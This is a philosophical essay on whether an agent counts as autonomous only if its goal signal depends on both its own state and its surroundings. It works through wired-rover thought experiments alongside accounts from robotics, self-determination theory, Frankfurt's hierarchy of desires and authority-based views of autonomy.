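# Must an autonomous agent's goals depend on both itself and its environment?

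## What a goal signal is and what the condition says

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek for "self" and "law". A region that claims autonomy rejects outsiders' authority over its affairs, and a person who claims it rejects their authority over some part of her life, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains. Roboticists and theoretical biologists also apply the word to machines and living cells, but they have not agreed on what it means there.

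One proposal holds that an agent is autonomous only if whatever sets its current goal lies inside the agent and responds both to the agent's own condition and to its surroundings. An agent fails this requirement if its goals come from outside, or from an inner process that runs regardless of what is happening around it. Under this proposal, an autonomous agent can still be influenced from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everything a person does responds to circumstances beyond her control, and the difficulty is to say which influences undermine autonomy and which merely play a part in it.

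### A thermostat and its dial

An agent, in the broad sense common in robotics, is a system that senses its environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent's behaviour serves to bring about or maintain. A household thermostat is about the simplest system that anyone describes in these terms. A person turns the dial to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the air temperature, switches the heating on when the reading drops below 20, and switches it off when the room is warm enough. Engineers call the 20 degrees the set point, which is the value that a feedback controller is designed to maintain.

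A goal signal is the variable inside an agent whose current value determines which goal the agent's behaviour serves. A thermostat's set point is a simple example. Turning the dial down to 16 changes the temperature the heating is meant to maintain, while opening a window cools the room and brings the heating on without changing that target.

A goal signal can be inside a device without originating there. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, holds that goal information such as a set point must be physically embodied in the agent's internal organisation. The thermostat meets that requirement because its 20-degree setting is stored in the position of a dial or the contents of a chip, but a person set it. Farnsworth notes that the goals of manufactured systems come from the engineer's design and then from the user's choice.

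Writers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) gives it as a standard example of the most basic kind. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies, in effect, that most people would refuse to call it a true agent, since it merely reacts and has no internal dynamics with which to evaluate alternatives. *Discovering Agents* (2022) asks whether a system would adapt its behaviour if the consequences of its actions changed. A thermostat already on the wall fails this test, because it would carry on as before if someone altered the heater. The thermostat taken together with its designers passes, because they would have built it differently had they known. The condition does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what an agent needs in order to be autonomous,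 and the thermostat alone lacks that whether or not it is an agent.

### Choosing the route and choosing the destination

A machine can make many choices without choosing its goals. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* describes a robot taxi that compares routes through a city until it finds one that arrives on time, and a more elaborate taxi that scores each route on time, cost and comfort. In both cases the passenger chose the destination. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, introduced the terms executive autonomy, for discretion over means, and motivational autonomy, for discretion over ends. Engineers usually mean executive autonomy. According to Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, people in artificial intelligence and robotics use "autonomy" for the capacity to operate without human guidance, and take for granted that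 the machine has a fixed goal. He finds this notion oddly weak compared with the philosophical one, the capacity to give oneself the law.

Goals come in layers, which blurs the line a little. Reaching the station is the taxi's goal relative to the turns it makes, but for the passenger it is only a means to catching a train. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, reserve "motivation" for the top layer. In their example, greed is a motivation rather than a goal because it specifies no state of affairs to achieve, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. They count an agent as autonomous if it generates its goals from its own motivations, and they treat a motivation at a given moment as a function of both the agent and its environment, which is already close to the condition.

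### Four ways to wire a rover

The example here is a rover, a small wheeled robot that always has one of two goals, recharging its battery or exploring. Its goal signal is a single on-board variable, set to 1 for recharging and 0 for exploring. The variable directs the software that steers, avoids rocks and finds the way to a charger. This software is the same in every version of the rover. Everything on the chassis, including the battery and clock, counts as the agent. The ground, the chargers and any people count as the environment. This boundary is a choice, and a different one could change the verdicts that follow. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents can be given many plausible boundaries.

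The versions differ only in what sets the variable.

The commanded rover has a radio link. An operator who works from a mission timetable presses a key, and the variable flips.

The reflex rover has no operator. The variable goes to 1 when the rover's camera detects a charger's beacon and to 0 when no beacon is in view, whether the battery is full or nearly flat.

The timer rover carries a clock that sets the variable to 1 for the last ten minutes of every hour and to 0 for the rest. The nearness of a charger makes no difference, and neither does anything else outside. (A rule that consulted only the battery gauge would make a less clean example, because steep slopes and cold nights drain batteries.)

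The two-factor rover's goal depends on its battery level and its distance from the nearest charger. Below 20 per cent charge, the goal is to recharge, wherever the rover is. Above 60 per cent, the goal is to explore. In between, the goal is to recharge only if a charger is within ten metres.

When the two-factor rover is at 40 per cent charge and a charger is five metres away, its goal is to recharge. If the charger is moved to fifty metres and the battery stays at 40 per cent, the goal becomes to explore. The goal also becomes to explore if the charger stays at five metres and the battery is raised to 80 per cent. Joint dependence means that a change in the surroundings alone can change the goal signal, and so can a change in the rover alone. The two factors need not both matter at every moment. For example, at 10 per cent charge the rover heads for a charger however far away it is.

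| Rover | What sets the goal signal | Can a change in the rover alone alter it? | Can a change in the surroundings alone alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded | An operator's key press | No | Yes |
| Reflex | A beacon in view | No | Yes |
| Timer | An on-board clock | Yes | No |
| Two-factor | Battery level and distance to a charger | Yes | Yes |

The commanded rover and the reflex rover have the same entries, although a person directs one and a lamp triggers the other, because "external" covers both instructions and stimuli. Castelfranchi separates autonomy from other agents and autonomy from the environment. The distinction is worth keeping because an operator, unlike a lamp, has purposes that the rover ends up serving, so an argument against being governed by instructions may not apply to stimuli.

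Rules of the two-factor kind are familiar in robotics. González Pérez, Negrete Martínez and colleagues, in *A Model for Combination of External and Internal Stimuli*, gave a simulated robot hunger, thirst and fatigue, and computed how strongly each need should drive its behaviour. Apart from a further term that starts at zero, their formula is

A = E × (α + Σ FⱼSⱼ)

Here A is the resulting activation, E is the strength of an internal need such as thirst, each Sⱼ is the strength of a relevant external signal such as the sight of water, each Fⱼ is the weight of that signal, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the need alone. With α at 0, the activation rises above zero only when the robot is thirsty and sees water. With α near 1, a strong thirst is enough, and the robot looks for water that it cannot yet see. If thirst is zero, the activation is zero, however much water is in view. González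 Pérez and colleagues compare ten earlier mechanisms, most of which added need and stimulus. They object that a strong enough stimulus can then set off an action when the need is negligible. Both adding and multiplying make the activation depend on need and stimulus, so joint dependence alone doesn't determine how much each contributes.

### The condition and its sources

In these terms, the condition is that an agent is autonomous only if it generates its own goal signal, and the signal depends jointly on the agent's state and its environment. Both requirements matter. Suppose the operator of the commanded rover abandons the timetable, watches the rover's battery level and a map of chargers, and enters exactly what the two-factor rule would produce. The goal signal now varies with the rover's state and its environment, but the rover still fails the condition because the operator generates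 the signal.

The words "only if" make joint dependence a necessary condition for autonomy. If the claim is true, the commanded, reflex and timer rovers are not autonomous, but the two-factor rover may not be either. Somebody chose its figures of 20 per cent and ten metres, and one may well doubt that a robot running on those numbers governs itself. Whether joint dependence is also sufficient is a separate and harder question.

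This form of the claim comes from Di Paolo and Iizuka's *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (2007), a robotics research report from the University of Sussex. They describe simulated agents that catch circles or diamonds according to a binary signal from outside, then ask whether an agent could supply that signal itself, in a way "jointly dependent on internal and environmental factors". They would not be happy to call an agent autonomous if the signal depended on only one kind of factor, because the agent would either be following outside instructions or, if the factors were all internal, taking no account of its situation. They call these constraints intuitive and argue for them only briefly. They built an agent that satisfies the condition, but presented it as an example of how not to model autonomy and concluded that autonomy is not a matter of internal versus external determination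 at all. They did not withdraw the claim that exclusive dependence on one side rules autonomy out.

Their reason is that internal and external factors both affect all behaviour, all of the time. That is plausible, but it does not make the condition trivial, because the condition is about the goal signal, not behaviour. The timer rover swerves around rocks like any other rover, but the rocks do not affect its goal.

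Margaret Boden published a similar idea earlier, in 1996. In her formula, which Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) quote in *Autonomy*, an individual is more autonomous the more its behaviour comes from self-generated inner mechanisms that are also "nicely responsive to the specific problem-situation". Boden treats autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas the condition is either met or not.

Farnsworth uses related wording in his account of free will. Among his requirements are that a non-random process inside the entity generates its "will", and that the entity may act otherwise in similar circumstances because it has generated a different will. He defines will as an intentional plan jointly determined by a goal and by information about the state of the entity (including its history) and usually, though not necessarily, of its environment. This supports the condition less than the shared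 word "jointly" suggests, because the plan depends on several things, while the goal is one of the inputs, an objective that the entity sets and maintains internally. His definition also makes the environment optional, whereas the condition requires it. The two are closer if an agent's goals can be layered. If the rover's overriding objective is to stay in operation, then "recharge now" looks more like a plan in Farnsworth's sense than a goal, and the two-factor rover's variable fits his definition of will fairly well.

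### Working unsupervised, and other senses of autonomy

In everyday use, an autonomous machine is one that works unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) measures an AI agent's autonomy by how far its designers meant it to run without a user taking part, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts that definition. Working unsupervised is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the condition. The timer rover could run alone on a plain for a month and still fail it, while a two-factor rover would pass even if it radioed for a tow every time it got stuck in sand. Luck and colleagues draw the same distinction when they argue that an agent does not lose its autonomy just because it depends on another to achieve a particular goal.

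Froese and colleagues also distinguished behavioural from constitutive autonomy, and much of the later literature relies on this distinction. Behavioural autonomy is the capacity for stable or flexible interaction with an environment, without outside intervention. An observer judges it from behaviour alone, so a system can have it even if a designer made the system the unit that it is. Constitutive autonomy belongs to systems that produce and maintain the organisation that makes them distinct systems. Living cells are the model case, and the usual criterion is organisational closure, roughly a network of processes that keep one another going. Froese and colleagues think the behavioural notion is so inclusive that "autonomous" may lose its meaning. They cite an author who applies "autonomous agent" to thermostats and even to remotely controlled Mars explorers. They find the constitutive notion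 more precise, but object that it applies mainly to actual organisms and excludes all current robots.

The condition requires more than behavioural autonomy but less than constitutive autonomy. A timer rover and a two-factor rover might visit the charger at the same times all afternoon, so a log of their movements would not distinguish them. Someone would have to move the charger or drain the battery and see whether the goal changed. Even that test would not reveal an attentive operator controlling a rover by radio. This is why Farnsworth considers behavioural definitions inadequate, because they do not address where the goals come from. To find that out, one has to open the rover and trace what feeds the variable, but one does not have to ask whether the rover built itself.

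## Why goals set from outside fall short of self-determination

An operator's keyboard sets the commanded rover's goal variable through a radio link, and a lamp on a charger sets the reflex rover's. Both are cases of external determination, in which something outside the agent, whether an instruction or a stimulus, fixes the goal signal. Di Paolo and Iizuka consider it clear that such agents are not autonomous: "No system that is simply driven externally can ever be autonomous." They argue that being driven negates self-determination, which is plausible but leaves out some steps.

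### The argument step by step

1. An agent determines its own goals only if it contributes something to which goal it pursues.
2. It contributes something only if a difference in its own state could have made a difference to the goal.
3. Under external determination, no difference in the agent's state would make a difference to the goal.
4. So an externally determined agent contributes nothing to which goal it pursues. At most, it determines the means.
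5. So it does not determine its own goals.

When the timetable calls for exploring at noon, the operator presses the key and the commanded rover sets off. It does so whether its battery is at 90 per cent or 12 per cent, though at 12 per cent it would probably strand itself. The rover still makes many decisions on the way, such as which side of a boulder to pass and how fast to take a slope. Such an agent can also be skilled: the best of Di Paolo and Iizuka's shape-catching agents had success rates above 85 per cent, but the outside signal alone determined which shape they went after.

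The argument also applies to the reflex rover, although nobody commands it. With a full battery, the rover stops exploring whenever a beacon comes into view, and with a nearly flat battery, it explores if no beacon is in view. Its own condition makes no difference to its goal. (A broken camera would, but only by cutting the rover off from the beacons.) A person could steer the rover by carrying a beacon around, but it is no more self-determined when the beacons stay in place and nobody is trying to influence it. This is usually called heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy. It means being governed by something other than oneself, which need not be a person. The argument doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, so it covers beacons as well as operators.

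The argument does not cover an attentive operator who enters whatever goal the two-factor rule would produce. In that case the rover's state affects its goal, so the third step is false. But the operator still decides how much a low battery matters, and she could later decide differently. One response is to define "contribute" more strictly, as the condition does, so that the agent itself must do the weighing. Another is to conclude that the problem was always the operator's authority over the goal, whether or not the rover's state affects it.

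### Influence without control

An autonomous agent need not be free of outside influence. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) defend the idea that an organism as a whole can be a cause of what happens in the world. One threat to this idea is external determinism, the view that states and events in the environment wholly determine what the organism does. In response, they require what they call endogenous activity, which means that a system must initiate its actions internally, at least to some degree, so that outside factors can influence its behaviour without determining it. If an observer could predict the system's behaviour from external states alone, it would not meet this requirement.

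A skin or cell membrane is not enough to meet this requirement. It blocks some outside events, but those that get through could still produce fixed responses in the system. For example, the reflex rover's casing keeps out sand and rain, but the input from its camera alone still sets its goal.

Potter and Mitchell give several kinds of evidence that organisms come closer to self-determination. Nearly all animals have central pattern generators, circuits that spontaneously produce rhythms and contribute to walking, swimming and flying. In brain scans, task-specific activity is typically only 1 to 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas. These findings show that a stimulus reaches a system that is already active, but not that this activity affects the system's goals, since a rover could run weather simulations constantly and still take its goal from a lamp.

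Potter and Mitchell give a more relevant example, bacteria that swim up or down chemical gradients. Biologists have traced a pathway from a receptor in the membrane, through a chain of signals, to the flagellum that moves the cell. It looks much like a wiring diagram for the reflex rover. But Potter and Mitchell point out that the cell's metabolic state constantly modulates this pathway, so the same stimulus can lead to different behaviour. The pathway looks self-sufficient only when experimenters hold the metabolic state constant. Similarly, if an experimenter kept the two-factor rover at 40 per cent charge, moving the charger in and out of range would switch the rover's goal every time, and the battery would wrongly seem irrelevant.

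Potter and Mitchell might grant the reflex rover some endogenous activity, since this comes in degrees and is a requirement on behaviour rather than on goals. If the rover remembers where the rocks are, nobody could predict its path from its present surroundings alone. But this concerns the rover's route, not its goal. Potter and Mitchell also don't regard endogenous activity as sufficient, since it is one of their eight criteria.

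### Employees and soldiers

Under this argument, a person can take up someone else's goal and still be self-determined, as long as her own state affects whether she pursues it. If an outside origin were enough to rule out self-determination, nearly everyone with a job would lack it at work. When a bookkeeper sends out invoices by Friday because her manager told her to, her own wants and beliefs also contribute to what she pursues. If she had found a better job or suspected that the invoices were fraudulent, she might have refused the same instruction.

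Soldiers are a harder case. Suppose an officer orders a volunteer to hold a bridge. The volunteer would refuse to shoot prisoners, so his convictions affect which orders he follows. But he will follow any lawful order, so the officer alone decides whether he spends the day on a bridge or in a kitchen. The verdict seems to depend on the level of the goal, since he contributed to the general goal of serving under orders but hardly at all to the specific goal of holding this bridge. The bookkeeper is in a similar position, though she probably has more room to object. A soldier drilled to obey automatically contributes to neither goal and differs little from the commanded rover.

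A conscript might hold a bridge because his army shoots deserters. His fear is a state of his own, and without it he would go home, so he contributes to his goal in the sense of making a difference to it. Few people would call him self-governing, so self-determination must require more than making a difference to one's goals.

### Goals that serve a motivation

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, offer computer scientists a precise way to say that an agent can adopt another's goal and remain autonomous. They use Z, a specification language based on set theory, to define a hierarchy. Stripped of the notation, it reads:

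- Object: a set of possible actions and a set of attributes
- Agent: an object with goals, where goals ≠ { }
- Autonomous agent: an agent with motivations, where motivations ≠ { }

Agency is deliberately defined so broadly that a cup holding coffee is an agent, because it satisfies the drinker's goal of storing the coffee. The cup has that goal only because the drinker does. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never begin, so some agents must generate their own goals from motivations such as greed.

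Their example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It is motivated by achievement, hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation. Normally it generates goals of attaching tyres. When its power runs low, it may replace them with the goal of recharging, and when it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. They consider the robot autonomous because it generates its goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them. It closely resembles the two-factor rover.

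In a later chapter, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe apply the framework to requests. An autonomous agent adopts another's goal only if doing so benefits it in terms of its own motivations, so anyone who wants its help has to persuade it or negotiate. A colleague asked to help with a paper may refuse, whereas a cup can be used without any persuasion. They also describe a case in which one man knocks another unconscious and uses him as a hat stand. The victim now serves the goal of holding hats, but he never adopted it, and they call his relationship obligatory. At the other extreme, an autonomous agent may generate the goal of submitting to someone else's authority when this serves its interests. The volunteer soldier fits this description well because he chose to submit to orders.

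A rover could work the same way if it had a radio and a "hunger" equal to 100 minus its battery percentage, and accepted a request to explore only when its hunger was below 60. It would accept the operator's request at 70 per cent charge and refuse it at 30 per cent. Unlike the attentive operator's rover, this one itself weighs the request against its hunger. The example leaves open whether her message works as an instruction or as information, and who installed the hunger and the threshold of 60.

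The framework's formal schema for an autonomous agent requires only that the set of motivations is not empty, and it treats motivations as a basic type with no inner structure. Luck and d'Inverno acknowledge that they have not addressed exactly how motivations generate goals. The claim that an autonomous agent's goals come from its motivations therefore rests on their prose definitions, not on the mathematics.

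The conscript is a more serious problem for Luck and d'Inverno. Holding the bridge serves his motivation of self-preservation, so he adopts the officer's goal for a motivational benefit, just as the bookkeeper adopts her manager's. Luck and d'Inverno also take autonomy to be absolute, something an agent either has or lacks, so they cannot say that the conscript has less of it than the bookkeeper.

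### Making an outside demand one's own

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, a psychological theory of human motivation, from research begun in the 1970s. Deci and Ryan (1987) divide intentional behaviour into self-determined and controlled. Controlled behaviour is heteronomous in both initiation and regulation. The conscript intends to hold the bridge, but his behaviour is controlled.

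Extrinsic motivation means doing something for the sake of a separate outcome, such as pay. Ryan and Deci (2000) argue in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* that it varies in how autonomous it is and can reflect either external control or true self-regulation. The difference depends on internalisation, the process by which a person adopts an outside demand and comes to endorse it.

*Can work climate foster pro-environmental behavior inside and outside of the workplace?* (2019) uses a company's waste-reduction policy to illustrate the less autonomous kinds of extrinsic motivation. Some employees comply because they believe that bonuses or promotion depend on it, which is the most controlled kind. Others comply to avoid feeling guilty. An employee's motivation is more autonomous if she complies because she thinks reducing waste is important, or because the aim has become part of her wider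 values. In all these cases, management set the policy and the employees' behavior looks the same.

In both self-determination theory and Luck and d'Inverno's account, then, a goal's outside origin does not determine whether an agent pursues it autonomously. But self-determination theory has a stricter standard. The employee who wants the bonus passes Luck and d'Inverno's test because the policy serves a motivation she has, but her behaviour is the most controlled of all. The behaviour of the employee who acts out of guilt is also controlled, although the pressure comes from within her.

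*Self-determination theory and work motivation* (Gagné and Deci, 2005) describes the proposal that rewards, deadlines and surveillance tend to diminish people's feelings of autonomy and shift the perceived cause of their actions from inside to outside themselves. This has limited bearing on the condition, which concerns what actually fixes the goal rather than what the agent feels or perceives. A skilfully manipulated person may feel perfectly free, and a rover presumably feels nothing.

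According to *Fear and the internalization of external regulation* (2026), psychologists also still know too little about what determines the level of internalisation a person reaches, beyond the satisfaction of some basic needs. The lowest level it describes is habit, in which a cue triggers the behaviour automatically, without any thought of the outcome. The drilled soldier has internalised obedience in this sense, but he still depends on his cues about as much as the reflex rover depends on its lamps.

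### Does it matter where a goal came from?

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, holds that an agent's autonomy depends on whether anyone retains authority over how it pursues a goal, not on where the goal came from. Ferreira calls the record of such authority a mandate. It states what the agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. An agent is delegated if it has a mandate and autonomous if it has none. An autonomous agent's goals may be ones it generated, ones its builder gave it at creation, or ones somebody handed over completely.

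Ferreira also separates authority from ownership. An owner does not have authority over a machine's behaviour just because they can switch it off. But a so-called self-driving car is delegated, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The paper is theoretical, so the view depends on how well its distinctions classify cases.

Ferreira's view sorts some of these cases very well. The argument from difference-making did not catch the case of the attentive operator, but Ferreira's view handles it easily because the operator retains authority over the rover's goals. The view also allows an autonomous agent's goals to originate outside it. Every agent's goals come from somewhere. Animals inherit their hunger, and people pick up many of their ambitions from their parents. If an outside origin counted against autonomy, it is hard to see which agents would qualify as autonomous.

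Political usage, which Ferreira does not discuss, arguably supports the view best. A former colony can keep its old ruler's legal code and still be autonomous, as long as the ruler can no longer impose or repeal its laws. It is more autonomous than a province that writes all its own laws but is subject to a minister's veto. In these cases, the power to overrule seems to matter more than who wrote the law.

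For Ferreira, an agent must do some appraising of its situation and revise itself in light of feedback. A thermostat is not an agent because it does not appraise its situation. Ferreira describes its response as triggered, since nobody commands it, but still accepts its set point as a minimal mandate and calls it a delegated system. The reflex rover is presumably not an agent either, so Ferreira would agree that it is not an autonomous agent, but only because it is not an agent at all.

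To compare the two views directly, suppose that the rovers are sophisticated enough to be agents by Ferreira's standard.

| Case | Does the goal signal meet the condition? | Is the rover autonomous for Ferreira? |
|---|---|---|
| The rover follows an operator's timetable | No | No |
| The rover weighs its battery and surroundings, and an operator could override it but never has | Yes | No |
| An operator gives the rover a final order, then gives up all authority over it | No | Yes |
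| The rover weighs its battery and surroundings, and nobody has authority over it | Yes | Yes |

The final order is the strongest case against Ferreira. Suppose the operator orders the rover to explore a crater and then destroys her access codes. Nothing inside the rover changes, and it keeps exploring regardless of its battery level. Yet on Ferreira's account, it has changed from a delegated agent into an autonomous one. The rover is like a soldier who still guards a bridge after his army has disbanded. If nothing in him could lead him to stop, he is free of everyone's authority, but it would be odd to say that he governs himself.

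The operator's unused override counts against the condition. This rover's goals continuously arise from its own state and its surroundings, but only as long as she chooses not to interfere. The condition does not take her into account, because she plays no part in producing the goals. Someone who thinks the province lacks autonomy while the minister can veto its decisions, even in years when he signs everything, will find this a serious omission.

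The condition is about how an agent comes to have its present goal, which one can investigate by draining batteries and moving chargers. Ferreira's view is instead about who may override the goal and who is responsible for the result, so one would study permissions and contracts. That question is probably more pressing for a company that wants to deploy an assistant. But answering it does not rebut the argument against external determination, because the answer does not explain what would make a goal the agent's own.

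The disagreement is also narrower than Ferreira's dismissal of origins suggests. In his formal model, how strongly a standing commitment moves the agent to act depends on, among other things, the agent's picture of the world and its own condition, which is close to joint dependence. Ferreira treats this as part of what makes a system an agent, and calls an agent "autonomous" only if nobody else has authority over it.

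## Why goals set by internal processes alone fall short too

The timer rover's clock sends it to recharge for the last ten minutes of every hour, regardless of commands, lamps or anything else outside it. This is internal determination, in which processes inside the agent set the goal signal and the environment does not affect them. Because the clock is part of the rover, the rover contributes everything to its choice of goal, so the argument against the commanded rover does not apply. Di Paolo and Iizuka still deny that such an agent determines itself, though they admit that this is less intuitive than denying it of an externally controlled agent.

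Their reason is that an agent closed to its surroundings "has nothing to determine itself against" and just carries on. They add that if blind persistence were the model of autonomy, we should think of mountains as alive, since mountains last so long. Mathematicians do use "autonomous" in roughly this way, for a system that obeys an equation of the form dx/dt = f(x), in which the rate of change depends only on the current state x and not on the time or any outside input. A clock fits that description well, but few people would say it governs itself.

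### The disputed premise

The argument can be set out like this:

1. An agent determines its own goal only if it settles on that goal in view of the surroundings in which it will pursue it.
2. It does so only if a difference in those surroundings could have made a difference to the goal.
3. Under internal determination, no difference in the surroundings would make a difference to the goal.
4. So an internally determined agent does not settle on its goal in view of its surroundings.
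5. So it does not determine its own goal.

If a sandstorm has buried the only charger within reach, the timer rover still sets off for it at ten minutes to the hour.

This argument depends almost entirely on its first premise, which requires a self-determining agent to contribute to its goals in a particular way, by taking account of the world. The argument against external determination assumed only that such an agent contributes something to its goals, which hardly anyone disputes. Three complaints about the timer rover might give a reason to think self-government needs the stronger requirement: the rover's goals can be pointless, it cannot correct them, and its clock controls it much as an operator would.

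### Pointless goals, uncorrected goals and inner commanders

The timer rover will drive to a charger even when its battery is full, and will leave one at 15 per cent charge because its timer has gone off. These are mostly failures of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes governing oneself badly from not governing oneself at all. A woman who puts her savings into a doomed restaurant is still managing her own money, though badly.

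Internal processes alone can sometimes set useful goals, and responding to the environment as well does not guarantee useful ones. If a satellite beamed power to the rover for the last ten minutes of every hour, the timer's schedule would be ideal, even though the timer would still not respond to the rover's surroundings. A two-factor rover that ignored its battery until the charge fell to 2 per cent would often strand itself, despite responding to both its battery and its surroundings.

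The complaint about correction is more serious. The timer rover's camera registers the buried charger, and the steering software uses the image to avoid soft sand, but the image has no effect on the goal variable. Di Paolo and Iizuka observe that pursuing a goal normally ends in success, abandonment or frustration. They call behaviour that ends in none of these ways compulsive and possibly pathological, like that of a moth at a candle. On the hour, the timer rover does stop trying to recharge, but not because it has succeeded or failed.

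Compulsion is a standard example of lost self-government. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, quotes A. J. Ayer's remark that a kleptomaniac would steal no matter what he resolved to do. The comparison with the rover is imperfect because the kleptomaniac's impulse overrides a resolution, whereas the rover has no view about its goals for the clock to override. Still, this complaint bears on autonomy, because revising one's aims is a large part of governing oneself. But it does not show that the revision must draw on the outside world. A person can drop an ambition after noticing that it conflicts with another, without any new information from outside.

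Di Paolo and Iizuka object to the idea of an inner commander, arguing that if one part of a system controls the whole, the system is controlled rather than self-determined. They reject theories that explain behaviour as a response to stimuli and theories that explain it as the satisfaction of inner drives, because both give the agent a "role of obedience". If the rover's clock were moved to a hilltop a few hundred metres away and connected by radio, the rover would behave exactly as before, but it would now be a commanded rover. If moving the clock can remove the rover's autonomy, the rover probably had little autonomy before the move.

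The two-factor rover's rule could also run on a computer on the hilltop, which would receive the battery level and the distance to the charger by radio. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept this. They object to any separate module that controls the rest of the system, even one that responds to both the agent and its environment. So this objection gives no reason to prefer joint dependence to internal determination.

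The claim that an agent does not govern itself if one part of it controls the rest also seems too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can govern herself without occupying two standpoints, one that rules and one that is ruled. A parliament is one part of a country and controls the rest, but people do not usually conclude that the country lacks self-government. They would worry if the parliament ignored elections, petitions and the news. The rover's clock is unresponsive in this way, but this repeats the complaint about correction, and much of what the clock ignores, such as the battery, is inside the rover.

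### Flipping a coin

To test whether the clock's real fault is its rigidity, suppose engineers replace it with an electronic coin. At the start of every hour, a circuit samples the thermal noise in a resistor and sets the goal to recharging or exploring with equal probability. Nobody can predict the result, and the rover could get either goal from exactly the same state.

Farnsworth does not think this helps, because "randomness is not a choice". An agent needs a criterion to choose between options, and a random outcome does not depend on one. He agrees with many philosophers that it would be unreasonable to hold an agent responsible for an action ultimately caused by thermal noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar puzzle about people. If no earlier state of affairs determines a person's attitude, it is hard to see how she could determine it. The coin is inside the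 rover, but the rover's battery, memory and plans influence the result no more than the chargers do.

Farnsworth's test for whether an action has a purpose makes the point more exact. The action must carry information about how well the agent functions afterwards, and it must also satisfy

⟨F | a⟩ > ⟨F | r⟩

Here F is how well the agent functions, a is the action, r is a random comparison, and the angle brackets denote averages. If the rover's choice of goal counts as the action, the coin rover cannot pass, because its goals are themselves the random comparison. The timer rover might pass if its schedule happened to suit the terrain. (Noise also complicates attempts to put a number on self-determination.)

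So the objection from randomness rules out the coin but not the clock, which is neither random nor external. Farnsworth even holds that the agent alone must determine the goal by which it chooses, so on this point he is closer to the internalists than to Di Paolo and Iizuka.

Choosing by chance does no harm when the options are equally good. The philosopher Susan Wolf distinguishes choosing on no basis when there is none from choosing on no basis when one is available, and asks why anyone would want the ability to do the second (*Freedom within Reason*, reviewed in Fischer and Ravizza, 1992, *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*). A shopper who tosses a coin between two identical tins of soup is doing the first. The coin rover does the second when it tosses its coin at 5 per cent charge with a charger beside it.

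### Frankfurt's hierarchy

The clock and the coin are easy to criticize because neither depends on the rest of the rover or on the world. A harder case is a sealed rover with a long-lasting power source, a library of maps and a planner that compares its projects, drops the inconsistent ones and sets its goal from those that remain. The steering software still uses the camera, but the planner has received no observations since launch. This rover can correct its goals, but only by reflecting on what it already has.

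Harry Frankfurt's account of the will suggests how such an agent might govern itself. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that a person's will is the desire that moves her to act, and that a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. *Freedom as Satisfaction?* explains that one can want a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a therapist might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug.

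On Frankfurt's view, a person has free will if she is free to have the will she wants. An unwilling addict lacks free will because his craving moves him against his second-order volition. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has no second-order volitions and follows its strongest inclination. The timer rover is at best a wanton, and so is the two-factor rover, even though it responds to chargers, because neither has any preference about which goal should move it.

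The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Frankfurt's hierarchy as one of several theories in which people are autonomous when their motives fit their own point of view. It calls these theories "doubly internalist" because neither the origin of a person's attitudes nor their relation to reality matters. For example, suppose a man has spent thirty years building a perpetual-motion machine. No physics lesson has ever changed his mind, and he wholeheartedly approves of his devotion to the project. He is wasting his time, but he plausibly governs himself.

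Strict versions of these theories count a willing addict, who is glad of his addiction, as autonomous. But according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt himself thinks the willing addict's will is not free, though he may still be morally responsible for taking the drug. The craving would have moved him even if he had wanted it not to. So free will in Frankfurt's sense requires more than approval, because the will must also depend on what the person wants it to be. This resembles half of joint dependence, since the will must depend on the agent's state but need not depend on the world.

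Watson doubts that the hierarchy explains what it is supposed to explain. Second-order desires are just more desires, he argues, and they have no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn, which starts a regress. Frankfurt's early reply was that a decisive commitment brings the regress to an end. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's complaint that this is arbitrary, and reports that Frankfurt later conceded that the notion was "terribly obscure". The sealed rover shows why this matters. Its engineers could add a second variable that approves whatever goal the planner selects, but it is hard to see how one more variable would make the goal the rover's own. (Manipulated desires, including manipulated second-order ones, raise the further question of where an agent's standards come from.)

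### A will deaf to reasons

Reasons-responsive accounts hold that inner harmony is not enough for an agent to govern herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also require her motives, or the processes behind them, to respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. The encyclopedia lists Wolf, Fischer and Ravizza among their defenders. The man in the shed fails this test if he could never respond to a proof, an unpaid bill or an ultimatum from his wife.

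There are two possible reasons to say that he is not governing himself at all, rather than governing himself badly. The first is that doing something badly enough amounts to not doing it. Someone who moves chess pieces without looking at her opponent's moves is hardly playing chess. The second is that a person who wants to do only what she has good reason to do, but backs a motive because she is badly wrong about the facts, has not really authorised what she is doing. Similarly, a woman who signs a contract of sale believing it is a lease has, in a clear sense, not agreed to sell.

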